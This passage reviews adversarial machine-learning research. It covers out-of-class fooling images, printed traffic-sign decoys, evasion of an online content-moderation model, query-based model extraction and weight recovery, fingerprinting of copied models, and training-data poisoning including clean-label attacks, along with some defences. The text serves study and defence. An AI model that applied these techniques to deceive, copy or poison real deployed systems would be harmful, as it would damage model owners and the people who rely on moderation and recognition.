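### Starting from a picture of something else

An out-of-class input can be a recognisable image. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) started from images that belonged to none of a classifier's classes and altered them slightly until the classifier returned a label they had chosen. They used 11 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The starting images came from other datasets, a collection of internet photographs, or random noise.

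The alteration is needed because unaltered images from elsewhere make poor attacks. In a demonstration, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave such images an average confidence of 53%, and their labels were whatever it happened to return. After the alteration, it labelled every image "cat", with an average confidence of 100%.

Many outlier detectors reject an input if its confidence is too low, so an attacker who raises the confidence of the chosen label also gets the image past them without any extra work. Sehwag and colleagues tested two such detectors on CIFAR-10 networks, setting both to accept 95% of genuine images. ODIN first rescales the scores and adjusts the input slightly, to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The other, a confidence-calibrated classifier, is trained to give nearly uniform probabilities to synthetic outliers.

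ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered images from each outside dataset. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, ODIN missed between 97.4% and 99.8% of the altered images from four of the five sources. It missed only 4.2% from the fifth, random noise, but with a different network the attack on noise succeeded almost every time. The calibrated classifier missed at most 47.5% of the altered images. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the classifier's gradients gave their search little useful information, so another kind of search might get more images past it.

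Defences against ordinary adversarial examples didn't work well against out-of-class inputs either. In adversarial training, one of the best-known defences, developers train a network on examples altered to cause errors. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, attacks that started from CIFAR-10 images produced the chosen label 22.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for attacks that started from ImageNet pictures and 87.9% for those that started from random noise. For an MNIST network, the rate rose from 1.5% with digits to more than 95% with photographs or noise. This makes sense because the training only covers inputs close to genuine examples. The starting image still matters, though, as attacks on the CIFAR-10 network that began with handwritten digits succeeded only about 5% of the time.

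Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, removed the need to alter an image. They used StyleGAN, an image generator that turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). They searched for the z that minimises the cross-entropy loss between the classifier's output for G(z) and a chosen label, so that the classifier gives that label a high probability. This is again network inversion, but restricted to pictures that the generator can make. The result is a human or cartoon face that the classifier labels as, for instance, an aeroplane.

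With access to the classifier's gradients, the attack produced the chosen label in 97% to 100% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign classifiers. With access only to the outputs and up to 25,000 queries, the rate was 62% to 97%. These attempts counted as successes if the chosen label ranked first, whatever its probability. The tests against the ODIN detector were stricter because an image also had to pass the detector. With gradients, the average success rate was still at least 86% on CIFAR-10 and 69% on traffic signs. Without gradients, it fell as low as 40% on CIFAR-10 and 9.5% on traffic signs.

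Hu and Pang present their method as a way to use ready-made generators, and it doesn't require a special one. In their experiments, however, they trained the StyleGAN models themselves, on faces and cartoons reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. In attacks on traffic-sign recognition that didn't use gradients, their method succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with at most 27% for older attacks. But they allowed the older attacks only small changes to a fixed image, while their search could choose any face the generator produces.

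### Newer ways to invert a network

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, train a new generator against the classifier they want to fool. They use "counterfeits" to mean synthetic inputs that a classifier labels confidently even though they differ greatly from its training data. Their generator learns to minimise

L = α·L_KL + β·L_CE + γ·L_Cosine + δ·L_Ortho.

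The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the classifier's output distribution differs from a target that puts all the probability on one class. L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the intended class. L_Cosine penalises generated images whose features are too similar, and L_Ortho pushes those features to be independent. The Greek letters are the weights of the terms, but Suhail and Sethi give no values for them.

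The first two terms overlap more than they appear to in the formula. When the target puts all its probability on one class, the divergence of the output from that target is also the negative logarithm of the intended class's probability. If Suhail and Sethi calculate the divergence in that direction, the two terms are equivalent to one term with a larger weight.

A bigger problem is that nothing in the formula pushes the generated images away from the training data. The last two terms only make the images different from each other. As evidence, Suhail and Sethi show pictures for MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with confidence values close to 100%. They report no distance from the training data, although measuring how far each picture is from its nearest training example would have been simple. This check matters because *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* (2024), which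 describes the method they adapted, acknowledges that inversion may sometimes produce images that resemble the training data. The pictures therefore support the claim about confidence better than the claim about distance.

In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) go back to calculating an input from a chosen output, but undo the network one layer at a time. They take logarithms of the desired probabilities to recover the scores, up to a constant. They then reverse the activation function, which must be invertible. Next, they reverse the weighted sums with a pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest input that fits them exactly, or as nearly as possible if no exact fit exists. When a layer has more inputs than outputs, some changes to its input don't affect its output, so they add a random combination of these changes and continue to the layer below. Finally,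 they run the resulting input through the network to check it.

The two-feature classifier, with its score 2a − b, shows why this can lead far from the data. Suppose we want a 0.88 probability of red, which corresponds to a score of 2. The pseudoinverse gives the point (0.8, −0.4). Moving along (1, 2) doesn't change the score, so we can add any multiple of it. Adding 0.2 times (1, 2) gives (1, 0), the typical red example, and adding 9.2 times gives the distant point (10, 18), which has the same score.

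Pattichis and colleagues tested the method on small, fully connected MNIST networks with one, two and six layers. The networks gave the chosen digit a probability of at least 0.9 for each image. Images from the one-layer network looked a little like digits, while those from the deeper networks looked random. The researchers also found random-looking images for two transformers fine-tuned on MNIST, but with a separate method based on a standard root-finding algorithm. They concluded that the images become more random as networks become more complex, but some of that randomness comes from the methods, since the first adds random changes at every layer and the second starts from a random image. The researchers didn't measure the images' distance from the training data either.

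### Decoys for working systems

A decoy input is an out-of-class input given to a classifier to make it detect something that isn't there. Nguyen and colleagues imagined several in 2014 but didn't build any of them. Their examples included white noise that a security system accepts as a face or a voice, and a background pattern that makes a search engine misjudge the subject of a web page.

Sehwag and colleagues made and printed out-of-class inputs for a traffic-sign recognition system, starting from logos and made-up signs that belonged to none of its classes. They changed the logos too slightly for people to notice and altered the made-up signs freely within a set area. Because a printed sign has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, they included random changes in size, angle and lighting in the search. The classifier had 98.5% accuracy on ordinary test images,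 and it gave the made-up signs the intended label 95.2% of the time. The second figure shows that a decoy can still work after being printed and photographed, but it doesn't measure how a vehicle would react. Passers-by don't have to mistake the decoy for a traffic sign, and they may see only an odd logo and have no reason to report it.

The other target was Clarifai's online content-moderation model, which sorted images into "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs". Sehwag and colleagues could see only its outputs, so they estimated the gradients from repeated queries. They started with 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise, all of which the model labelled "safe", and were able to get each of the other four labels for every image. On average, the attack took about 3,000 queries and the confidence was 70%. They suggest that an attacker with many fake accounts could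 upload such images in bulk and leave human moderators to check harmless content. They did not test bulk uploading, and an attacker who wanted thousands of different images would first have to send the service millions of queries.

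## Synthetic queries that copy a model or identify a copy, from 2016

Sehwag and colleagues' attack on Clarifai's moderation model took so many queries because they had to estimate the model's gradients. With a copy of the model, they could have calculated the gradients on their own computer and sent the service only the finished image. Model extraction produces such a copy, called a substitute model, and queries near the target's decision boundary are especially useful for it. A model's owner can also use near-boundary inputs to test whether someone else's model is a copy.

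### Why queries near the boundary are informative

Suppose the two-feature classifier, whose boundary is the line b = 2a, returns only "red" or "blue". Someone who wants to copy it knows that the boundary is a line through the origin and that the point (1, 0) is red, but doesn't know the line's angle. If they move anticlockwise around the unit circle from (1, 0) through half a circle, or π radians, the label changes exactly once, at 1.107 radians.

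The quickest way to find that angle is to bisect, as in Freund and colleagues' example of an unknown threshold. A query at 1.571 radians (a quarter circle) returns blue, so the boundary is between 0 and 1.571. A query at 0.785 returns red and one at 1.178 returns blue, so the boundary is between those two angles. After n queries, the remaining interval is π/2ⁿ radians wide, so 12 queries reduce it to less than 0.001 radians.

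Querying random directions is much less efficient. Only the red query and the blue query closest to the boundary help locate it, and with n queries each is about π/n away from it on average. A guess halfway between them is off by about π/(2n) on average, so bringing the average error down to 0.001 takes roughly 1,600 random queries.

In this example, a query's distance from the origin doesn't affect its label, so the query can be anywhere along its direction, even far from the training data. The person copying the model therefore gains nothing by making queries realistic.

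A deep network has no single angle to find, but a query is still wasted if the attacker can already predict the answer. The attacker doesn't know where the target's boundary is, so the usual solution is to train a rough copy and use it to choose the next queries.

### Growing a query set from a few examples

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used a method of this kind against classifiers that returned only labels:

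1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them, and train a substitute on the answers.
3. For each input x, use the substitute to calculate whether increasing each pixel would raise or lower the probability of the label that the target gave. Make a new input, x + λ · sign(gradient), where λ is a fixed step size.
4. Add the new inputs to the old ones and return to step 2.

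They tested it on a digit classifier that they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that hid the model from them. They started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. Each round doubled the set. After six rounds, or 6,400 queries, the substitute classified 67.00% of MNIST test digits correctly. A substitute that started from 150 real MNIST images reached 81.20%. MetaMind's model had 94.97% accuracy.

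These copies were poor but good enough for making adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues used the substitutes' gradients to change each pixel of test digits by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits made with one substitute and 84.24% of those made with the other. With 800 queries, they reached misclassification rates of 96.19% against a model trained through Amazon and 88.94% against one trained through Google.

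An attacker who wants to use the copy in place of the original needs it to match the original more closely. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call the closeness of this match "fidelity". In a further experiment with digits, a substitute gave the same label as its target for 78.01% of test images after nine rounds. Papernot and colleagues raised this to 89.28% by periodically reversing the sign of λ. They suggested that repeated steps in one direction had pushed pixel values beyond their permitted range, so the values had to be cut off.

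The two-feature classifier suggests another reason. Reversing the sign sends some queries towards the boundary, where the answers are harder to predict. With λ = 0.1, a positive step moves the red example (1, 0) to (1.1, −0.1), which raises its score from 2 to 2.3 and takes it further from the boundary. A negative step moves it to (0.9, 0.1), which lowers its score to 1.7.

Doubling the set each round, starting from 100 images, takes 102,400 queries after ten rounds, which is more than the number of images in MNIST. Papernot and colleagues reduced this to 3,600 by extending only 400 randomly chosen inputs in each later round. Fidelity fell to 82.90%, which was still better than with the original method.

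They had also tried choosing queries with Gaussian noise, but the substitutes failed to learn. They thought this was probably because noise doesn't represent the inputs the target was trained on. Their successful queries didn't look realistic either, but all were derived from recognisable digits.

### Near-boundary queries to commercial services

In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) aimed at the boundary more directly. They altered images into adversarial examples, which tend to lie near a boundary, and used the target's answers to train a substitute. They also selected the most informative queries and started from a network already trained for another task, so the substitute didn't have to learn everything about images from the queries.

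Yu and colleagues attacked services from Microsoft, Face++, IBM, Google and Clarifai, whose tasks included recognising flowers, faces and emotions and detecting offensive images. They claim near-perfect performance with significantly fewer queries than earlier attacks. The slides for Black Hat's *CloudLeak* talk list about 7,000 queries and low accuracy for Papernot and colleagues' attack, and about 66,000 to 111,000 queries and high accuracy for three others. The comparison is rough because the attacks had different targets, ranging from about 45,000 to 200 million parameters.

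### Queries that need not look real

Krishna and colleagues (2020) copied language classifiers and question-answering models by querying them with random sequences of words. They added a few simple rules for particular tasks, such as making up a question from words in the accompanying passage. The copies performed somewhat worse than the originals, and the queries cost at most a few hundred dollars. A person couldn't have answered most of these questions sensibly, but the original models' answers still contained information about how those models worked.

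Two differences could explain why random queries worked here when noise had failed for Papernot and colleagues. First, Krishna and colleagues started from BERT, a public language model that had already learned a great deal from ordinary text, so they only had to teach it how the target used that knowledge. Papernot and colleagues trained each substitute from scratch. Second, random words are still real words, whereas random pixels don't form even small parts of a digit.

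Data-free extraction replaces the attacker's starting examples with a generator. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), the generator G turns random numbers z into an image, which goes to both the target V and the substitute S. If L measures how much their outputs differ, the training problem is

min over S, max over G, of the average of L(V(G(z)), S(G(z))).

The substitute learns to match the target, while the generator learns to produce images on which the substitute and target disagree. The formula doesn't reward realism. *MEGEX* (2021) explains that the generator learns to make inputs that help train the substitute at its current stage, rather than learning the distribution of real inputs.

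The method needs many queries because improving the generator requires the gradient of the disagreement, which depends partly on the hidden target. The attacker estimates this gradient by changing an image slightly in several random directions and seeing how the target's output changes. With m directions, one estimate takes m + 1 queries, none of which trains the substitute directly. *Data-Free Model Extraction* reports copies with 99% of the target's accuracy on photographs of house numbers after 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10 after 20 million. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the attacker made 400 queries for each image the owner used. An attacker who can find suitable real images will therefore usually prefer them.

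These estimates are harder to make when a service returns only a label, because a small change to an image usually leaves the label the same. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes two later methods that need fewer queries. DisGUIDE compares the predictions of more than one copy, which the attacker can do without querying the target. IDEAL sends the target the generated images that the copy classifies most confidently. This is nearly the opposite of choosing queries near the decision boundary, and it may work because many of the generated images that the copy is uncertain about resemble no class.

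*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) cites a theoretical result that extraction can succeed with queries completely unrelated to the training data, even if the owner randomly returns wrong labels, as long as this happens less than half the time. The result guarantees that a suitable attack exists for a given type of model, but not that the attack is efficient for a large network.

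### Recovering the weights from labels alone

Cryptographers have tried to recover a network's actual weights, much as they would recover a cipher's secret key. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, developed a method for ReLU networks that return only a label.

Their method relies on bends in the decision boundary. The boundary is flat as long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, and it usually bends where one does.

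For example, suppose a network labels an input red if a + max(0, b) is greater than 1. The boundary is the vertical line a = 1 where b is negative and the sloping line a + b = 1 where b is positive. It bends at (1, 0), where the unit max(0, b) switches, and someone who sees only labels can find this bend by following the boundary.

The attack recovers one layer at a time:

1. Bisect between two inputs with different labels to find a point on the boundary.
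2. Follow the flat piece of boundary until it changes direction, and record the bend and the directions of the two pieces that meet there.
3. Repeat this many times and group the bends that come from the same unit. With enough of them, calculate the unit's weights up to an unknown multiplier.
4. Find the multiplier's sign, which determines on which side of the bend the unit is active. Its output changes only on that side, so units in later layers tend to switch sooner there. Compare the distances on both sides at many bends and take a majority vote.

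Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and treat them as the inputs to the second.

Carlini and colleagues recovered 935,370 parameters of a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 832 units in four hidden layers. The previous hard-label attack had worked on networks with at most four hidden units, and would have taken on the order of 2²⁵⁶ steps on this one. The network's accuracy was only 52%, which is normal for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, while a good vision transformer reaches 99.5%.

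They demonstrated the parts of the attack separately, with some help that a real attacker wouldn't have. At each layer, they assumed they had recovered all the earlier ones perfectly. They calculated the direction of the boundary from the network's weights instead of estimating it from queries. They also left out the time needed for grouping the bends, which would have taken weeks with a simple implementation. The experiment is good evidence that labels contain enough information to determine the weights, but it wasn't a complete attack on a hidden model.

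In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) disputed the claim that the work always grows at a manageable rate. Some units are active for almost every input, so the attacker rarely sees them switch. Even one such unit can stop the attack, and the number of queries needed to find an input that switches it off can grow exponentially with the network's depth. Ito and colleagues got around this by inferring the unit's effect from bends caused by the next layer.

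The same researchers later carried out the whole attack using only labels, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). Their method for finding the signs reuses the bends already collected, so it needs no further queries. They describe the attack as the first such demonstration on trained deep networks. Carlini and colleagues had added a complete attack to their paper, but on an artificial network whose weights made the signs easier to recover.

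Each of the four networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units and about 14,000 parameters. The attack took roughly 5.3 billion queries for each shallower network and 106 billion for each deeper one. At 1,000 queries a second, it would take about two months for a shallower network and more than three years for a deeper one. Anyone could train such a network on 60,000 public images in far less time. The method would make more sense against a model whose training data an attacker couldn't obtain, but such a model would probably be larger.

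The copies gave the same label as the originals for between 98.5% and 100% of 100,000 test inputs, all of which were Gaussian noise and therefore out-of-class. Agreement on real digits could be lower, because the attack didn't recover units that were active for at most 1% of the noise inputs, and some of these units might be active more often for digits. But a large difference seems unlikely, because the hidden-layer weights that the attack did recover were accurate to about one part in 100,000.

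Both attacks also assume that the target accepts any list of numbers, with very fine precision. In one part of their experiment, Carlini and colleagues started from random points with values between −5 and 5, but the network's real pixel values were between 0 and 1, so most of those points couldn't exist as images. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 levels per colour, would reject such values and prevent an attacker from bisecting very finely. A query that meets these requirements can still be unrecognisable to a person.

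Other work in 2026 is removing some remaining obstacles. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the slow grouping of bends with a faster test and reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, including on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address attackers who don't know the target's layout, whereas Ito and colleagues assumed that they did.

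### Near-boundary inputs as a fingerprint

An owner who suspects that someone has copied their model can often query the suspect model but not inspect its weights. Any two good classifiers agree on most ordinary inputs, so the owner uses inputs near the decision boundary, where separately trained classifiers are more likely to differ. The owner stores a set of these inputs with their own model's labels, sends the inputs to the suspect model and counts how many labels match.

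Le Merrer and colleagues proposed an early version called adversarial frontier stitching in 2017. They retrain the model slightly so that it correctly labels both adversarial examples that fooled it and similarly altered images that didn't. The stored answers then depend on small, unusual features of the model's decision boundary. IPGuard, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2019, leaves the model unchanged. It uses a form of network inversion to find inputs for which one class's score is slightly higher than another's and the remaining scores are lower.

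The chance of accusing an innocent developer depends on how often an unrelated model matches by luck. Suppose the owner stores 100 inputs and an unrelated model has an independent 50% chance of matching on each. It will match on at least 59 only about 4% of the time, so 59 might seem a reasonable threshold.

But unrelated models can agree much more often than that on strange inputs. Nguyen and colleagues' two networks with different starting weights agreed on about 64% of fooling images. If the chance of a match were also 64% here, an unrelated model would exceed the 59-match threshold about 87% of the time. Requiring 90 matches would reduce this to less than one in a million, if matches on different inputs were still independent. An owner should therefore set the threshold by testing models known to be unrelated, preferably ones trained on similar data.

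A high threshold makes a real copy easier to miss. Someone who has taken a model might fine-tune it (train it a little further) or prune it (remove weights that seem unimportant). Both can move the boundary, so the inputs closest to it aren't necessarily the best ones to store.

The two-feature classifier illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the owner stores three points that the original classifier labels blue. A thief fine-tunes a copy, changing its score from 2a − b to 2.2a − b. An honest competitor has separately built a classifier that assigns each point to the nearer cluster centre.

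| Stored point | Original | Fine-tuned copy | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.19, 0.4) | Blue | Red | Red |
| (0, 0.5) | Blue | Blue | Red |
| (0, 2) | Blue | Blue | Blue |

The first point is so close to the boundary that a small change in the weights moves it to the other side. The last is the typical blue example, which any competent classifier would label correctly. Only (0, 0.5) identifies the copy without wrongly flagging the competitor. IPGuard lets the owner set how far ahead the leading score must be, so the owner can search for inputs in this middle range. In Cao and colleagues' tests on photographs, it recognised fine-tuned and pruned versions of a model and distinguished them from separately trained ones.

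The stored inputs don't have to belong to any class, because the owner only checks whether two models respond similarly. However, a thief who expects the test could use an outlier detector to spot strange queries, then reject them or answer them at random. The owner would then need inputs that are near the decision boundary but look ordinary, which could be found by starting the search from real photographs, for instance.

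Copies made by extraction are harder to identify than stolen weights. Papernot and colleagues' substitutes disagreed with their target on at least a tenth of ordinary test digits, and would probably disagree much more often near its decision boundary. A fingerprint would be more likely to expose Ito and colleagues' nearly exact copies, which took billions of queries, than a rough copy that took a few thousand. The rough copy could still produce effective adversarial examples.

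## Generated and wrongly labelled examples as training poison, from 2017

Data poisoning changes the model itself, unlike attacks that fool or copy it. The earliest practical poisoning attacks corrupted spam filters and anomaly detectors, and from 2017 researchers began training networks to generate poisoned examples. Each example comes with a label, so a defender can check both whether the input looks normal and whether the label fits it.

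### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker wants examples that will do damage after someone else has trained on them. Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. If T is the clean training set, P the poison, V a separate set of clean examples and L the loss, the attacker chooses P to

maximise L(V, θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(T ∪ P, θ).

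The inner problem is ordinary training, which gives the weights θ*. The attacker solves the outer problem, whose solution depends on θ*. To cause only one particular mistake, the attacker can replace V with a single input and aim for a chosen wrong label.

The two-feature classifier illustrates the attacker's trade-off. Its weights are (2, −1), and it gives the typical red example, (1, 0), a 0.88 probability of being red. If the attacker adds one example labelled "blue", a training step of size 1 on that example subtracts p times the example from the weights, where p is the classifier's probability, before the step, that the example is red.

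| Poison, labelled "blue" | Distance from centre of blue cluster | Weights after the step | New probability of red at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 1.1 | (1.75, −1.5) | 0.85 |
| (1, 0) | 2.2 | (1.12, −1) | 0.75 |
| (10, 0) | 10.2 | (−8, −1) | 0.0003 |

The near-boundary input could pass for an unusual blue example, but it does almost nothing. The out-of-class input ruins the classifier because the step is proportional to the size of the input, but a filter that measures distance would catch it at once. (Further training on clean examples would undo some of this damage.)

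The poison's effect is harder to work out for a deep network. To improve the poison by following a gradient, the attacker needs to know how changing it would change the trained weights. Even one training step involves a second derivative for every pair of a weight and an input number. A small digit classifier with 784 inputs, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs has almost 40 million such pairs. Software can avoid writing them all out, but a real training run has thousands of steps, each depending on the one before, and the attacker would have to follow the poison's influence through all of them.

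### Training a generator to make the poison

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, attacked a digit classifier of exactly that size and a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The direct method they tried first changes one number in the poisoned image slightly, updates the target network on the image, and measures how the network's loss on clean examples changes. It repeats this for every number in the image, so each round takes 784 trials for a digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

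Their faster method produces the poison with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The target network takes a training step on the autoencoder's output. The resulting change in loss on clean examples, together with the target's gradients, guides the autoencoder's next update. With 1,000 clean examples to measure the loss, making one poisoned CIFAR-10 image took about 14 seconds instead of almost an hour, 239 times as fast. With ten clean examples, the method was 21 times as fast for CIFAR-10 and barely faster for digits.

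The target network updated itself on the poisoned image alone, with no clean examples in the same step to counteract it. The digit classifier's accuracy fell from 96.82% to about 17% with the autoencoder and 9% with the direct method, and the CIFAR-10 network's fell from 71.20% to about 21% with either. Even an ordinary digit with the wrong label brought accuracy down to roughly 70% in this setup. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining on a larger scale could weaken the attack, so their figures are better evidence of the method's speed than of the harm one bad image does in practice.

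When they started the direct method from random noise labelled "6", they expected an image very unlike a 6, but the result was a fuzzy image close to one. They guessed that an image with the right overall structure and the wrong details disrupts learning most. Starting from a genuine digit with a wrong label also did damage faster than starting from noise.

### pGAN and the price of looking normal

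Nothing in that method stops the poison from looking strange. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, added this requirement in a system they call pGAN, which trains three networks together:

- The generator G turns random numbers z into poisoned examples, all with a label the attacker has chosen.
- The discriminator D estimates the probability that an example with that label is genuine.
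- The classifier C stands in for the model under attack and trains on a mixture of genuine and poisoned examples.

The training problem is

min over G, max over D and C, of α · V(D, G) + (1 − α) · W(C, G).

V is the average of log D(x) over genuine examples plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over poisoned ones. V is high when the discriminator distinguishes the two kinds of example well. W is the negative of the classifier's training loss, in which the poisoned examples have weight λ and the genuine ones 1 − λ. The generator is therefore trained to produce examples that the discriminator classifies as genuine and the classifier gets wrong.

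The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At 1, the generator only imitates genuine examples. At 0, it only tries to hurt the classifier. (The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes α as the probability of evading detection, but it is just a weight, and the actual chance of evasion depends on the data and the filter.)

pGAN doesn't solve the two-level problem. When the generator updates, it looks at the classifier's loss on the poison, and not at the loss on clean examples, which is what the attacker really wants to raise. The hope is that if the classifier keeps getting some "5"s wrong, training on them will push its decision boundary into the territory of another digit. This shortcut is what makes the method affordable for deep networks.

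Muñoz-González and colleagues first tried pGAN on two slightly overlapping clusters of points drawn from two-dimensional Gaussians. They trained it with 500 points per cluster, then tested the poison on a separate logistic regression classifier, the same type as our red-and-blue one, trained on 40 genuine points and 8 poisoned ones. In the other experiments they poisoned neural networks, and they ran an outlier filter on the training set beforehand. They trained the filter on a few hundred trusted examples of each class and set it to keep 95% of genuine examples.

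| Classes, with the poison's label | Filter | α = 0 | α above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian clusters, labelled as one of them | No | Very effective | Very little effect |
| Digits 3 and 5, labelled "5" | Yes | Less effective than at 0.1 | At 0.1, error rose from 2.5% to over 9% with 30% poison; weaker at higher settings |
| Sneakers and ankle boots, labelled "ankle boot" | Yes | Very little effect | Most effective at 0.1, but less so than for digits |
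| Good email and spam, labelled "spam" | Yes | Effective | Effective even at high settings |
| Cars and trucks, labelled "truck" | Yes | Most effective | One type of error rose from 11% to 25%; a smaller rise overall |

The Gaussian experiment is consistent with the table for our own classifier. At α = 0, the poison was far from both clusters and did a lot of damage. At α = 0.2, it was close to genuine points, near the region where the clusters overlap, and hardly moved the boundary. Muñoz-González and colleagues say the problem was too simple for realistic poison to have much effect and that they meant the experiment only as an illustration.

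When the training data was filtered, poison usually did more damage if it was somewhat realistic. The filter removed many of the "ankle boots" generated without a realism constraint, so they did little harm. At a realism setting of 0.3, the fake boots looked like high-topped sneakers or low-topped boots, and some genuine pictures in the dataset are just as hard to tell apart. For digits, the filter rejected a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine examples at every setting from 0.1 upwards, because the generator avoids the unusual shapes that people sometimes write.

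Cars and trucks were the exception. Unconstrained poison was the most effective there because the filter did not flag it as an outlier, even though it was structured noise that no person would have taken for a truck. The filter measured distances between lists of pixel values, and those distances are a poor guide to outliers when each image has 3,072 values and genuine photographs vary so much. The poison could therefore pass the filter without looking like a truck.

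The main result for digits required poisoning 30% of a training set split equally between 3s and 5s. Because the poisoned examples replaced genuine 5s, about 60% of the "5"s were fake. The gap between the poisoned and clean classifiers also narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. A narrower attack, on a classifier for all ten digits, needed less poison. Poisoning a fifth of the 5s, or 2% of the whole set, increased the rate at which the classifier read 3s as 5s by 6.4 percentage points. These results all assume an attacker who knows the training data and the model, which Muñoz-González and colleagues admit is unrealistic in most cases.

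### Correctly labelled images that resemble a target

pGAN's attacker chooses the labels, so a person who looked at a "5" with the top of a 3 might correct it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, removed this weakness. Their attacker doesn't control the labels at all, and could simply leave pictures on the web for someone to collect. The aim is to make the finished classifier mislabel one particular image, which the attacker never alters.

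Suppose the target t is a photograph of an airplane that the attacker wants the classifier to call a frog. The attacker starts from a real frog picture b, and searches for an image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here f(x) is the activations of the network's last hidden layer, so the first term pulls x towards the airplane in feature space. The second term keeps x's pixels close to the frog's, and β sets how strictly it does so. The result looks like a frog, so any careful person will label it "frog".

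This works best in transfer learning, where a developer takes a network someone else trained, freezes its inner layers and trains only the last one. If two images have identical features, the last layer has to give them the same label. Training it to label the poison as a frog therefore makes it label the airplane as a frog too, if the features are close enough and the training succeeds.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a classifier for dogs and fish. They repeated the attack with 1,099 different targets, each time adding one poisoned image to 1,800 genuine ones, and every attack succeeded. The classifier's median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, and its accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack always worked partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them exactly, even an outlier.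 Shafahi and colleagues say such a success rate isn't generally possible. The attacker must also know the frozen layers, which is plausible because developers often use the same few public networks.

When a developer trains all the layers, one poisoned image isn't enough. In a test on CIFAR-10, retraining on a poisoned frog changed the network's early layers so that the frog's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the target airplane's features stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues then blended the target into each poisoned image at 30% opacity. With 50 poisoned images, each made from a different picture, they got a bird labelled as a dog in about 60% of trials. For airplanes labelled as frogs, the success rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for airplanes that the network already classified with low confidence. The network started from trained weights and was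 retrained for only ten epochs (passes through the data), which makes this easier than poisoning a model trained from scratch.

*MetaPoison* returned to the two-level problem and approximated it by looking ahead through part of the training. It reports that its clean-label poisoning works even when the developer trains a network from scratch, and also works on networks whose design and settings the attacker doesn't know.

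The poisoned images in *Poison Frogs!* look correctly labelled to people, but a defender can look for them in feature space, where a poisoned image labelled "frog" sits among airplanes. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) compares each training example's label with those of its nearest neighbours in feature space and discards the example if most of them disagree. The paper reports catching over 99% of the poison from two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10.

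### Labels that are wrong to people but not to a network

So far, "wrongly labelled" has meant that a person would reject the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network can still learn useful information from such labels.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers turned the training images of CIFAR-10 into adversarial examples, so that a classifier might take a picture of a dog, for instance, for a cat. They labelled each altered image with the classifier's intended mistake, in this case "cat", and trained a new network on the whole set. To a person, nearly every label in the set was wrong, yet the new network correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

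In that experiment they chose the new labels at random, so the visible content was almost useless for predicting them. A harder version always used the next class on the list. The visible content then predicted the label misleadingly, since every picture of a dog had the label of the class after "dog". A network that learned from what people see would have got almost every ordinary photograph wrong, but the new network got 43.7% of them right.

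Ilyas and colleagues concluded that images contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class, in both ordinary and altered photographs. An adversarial change adds the patterns of another class. A dog photo altered this way and labelled as the other class is therefore mislabelled according to the dog's shape but correctly labelled according to the added patterns.

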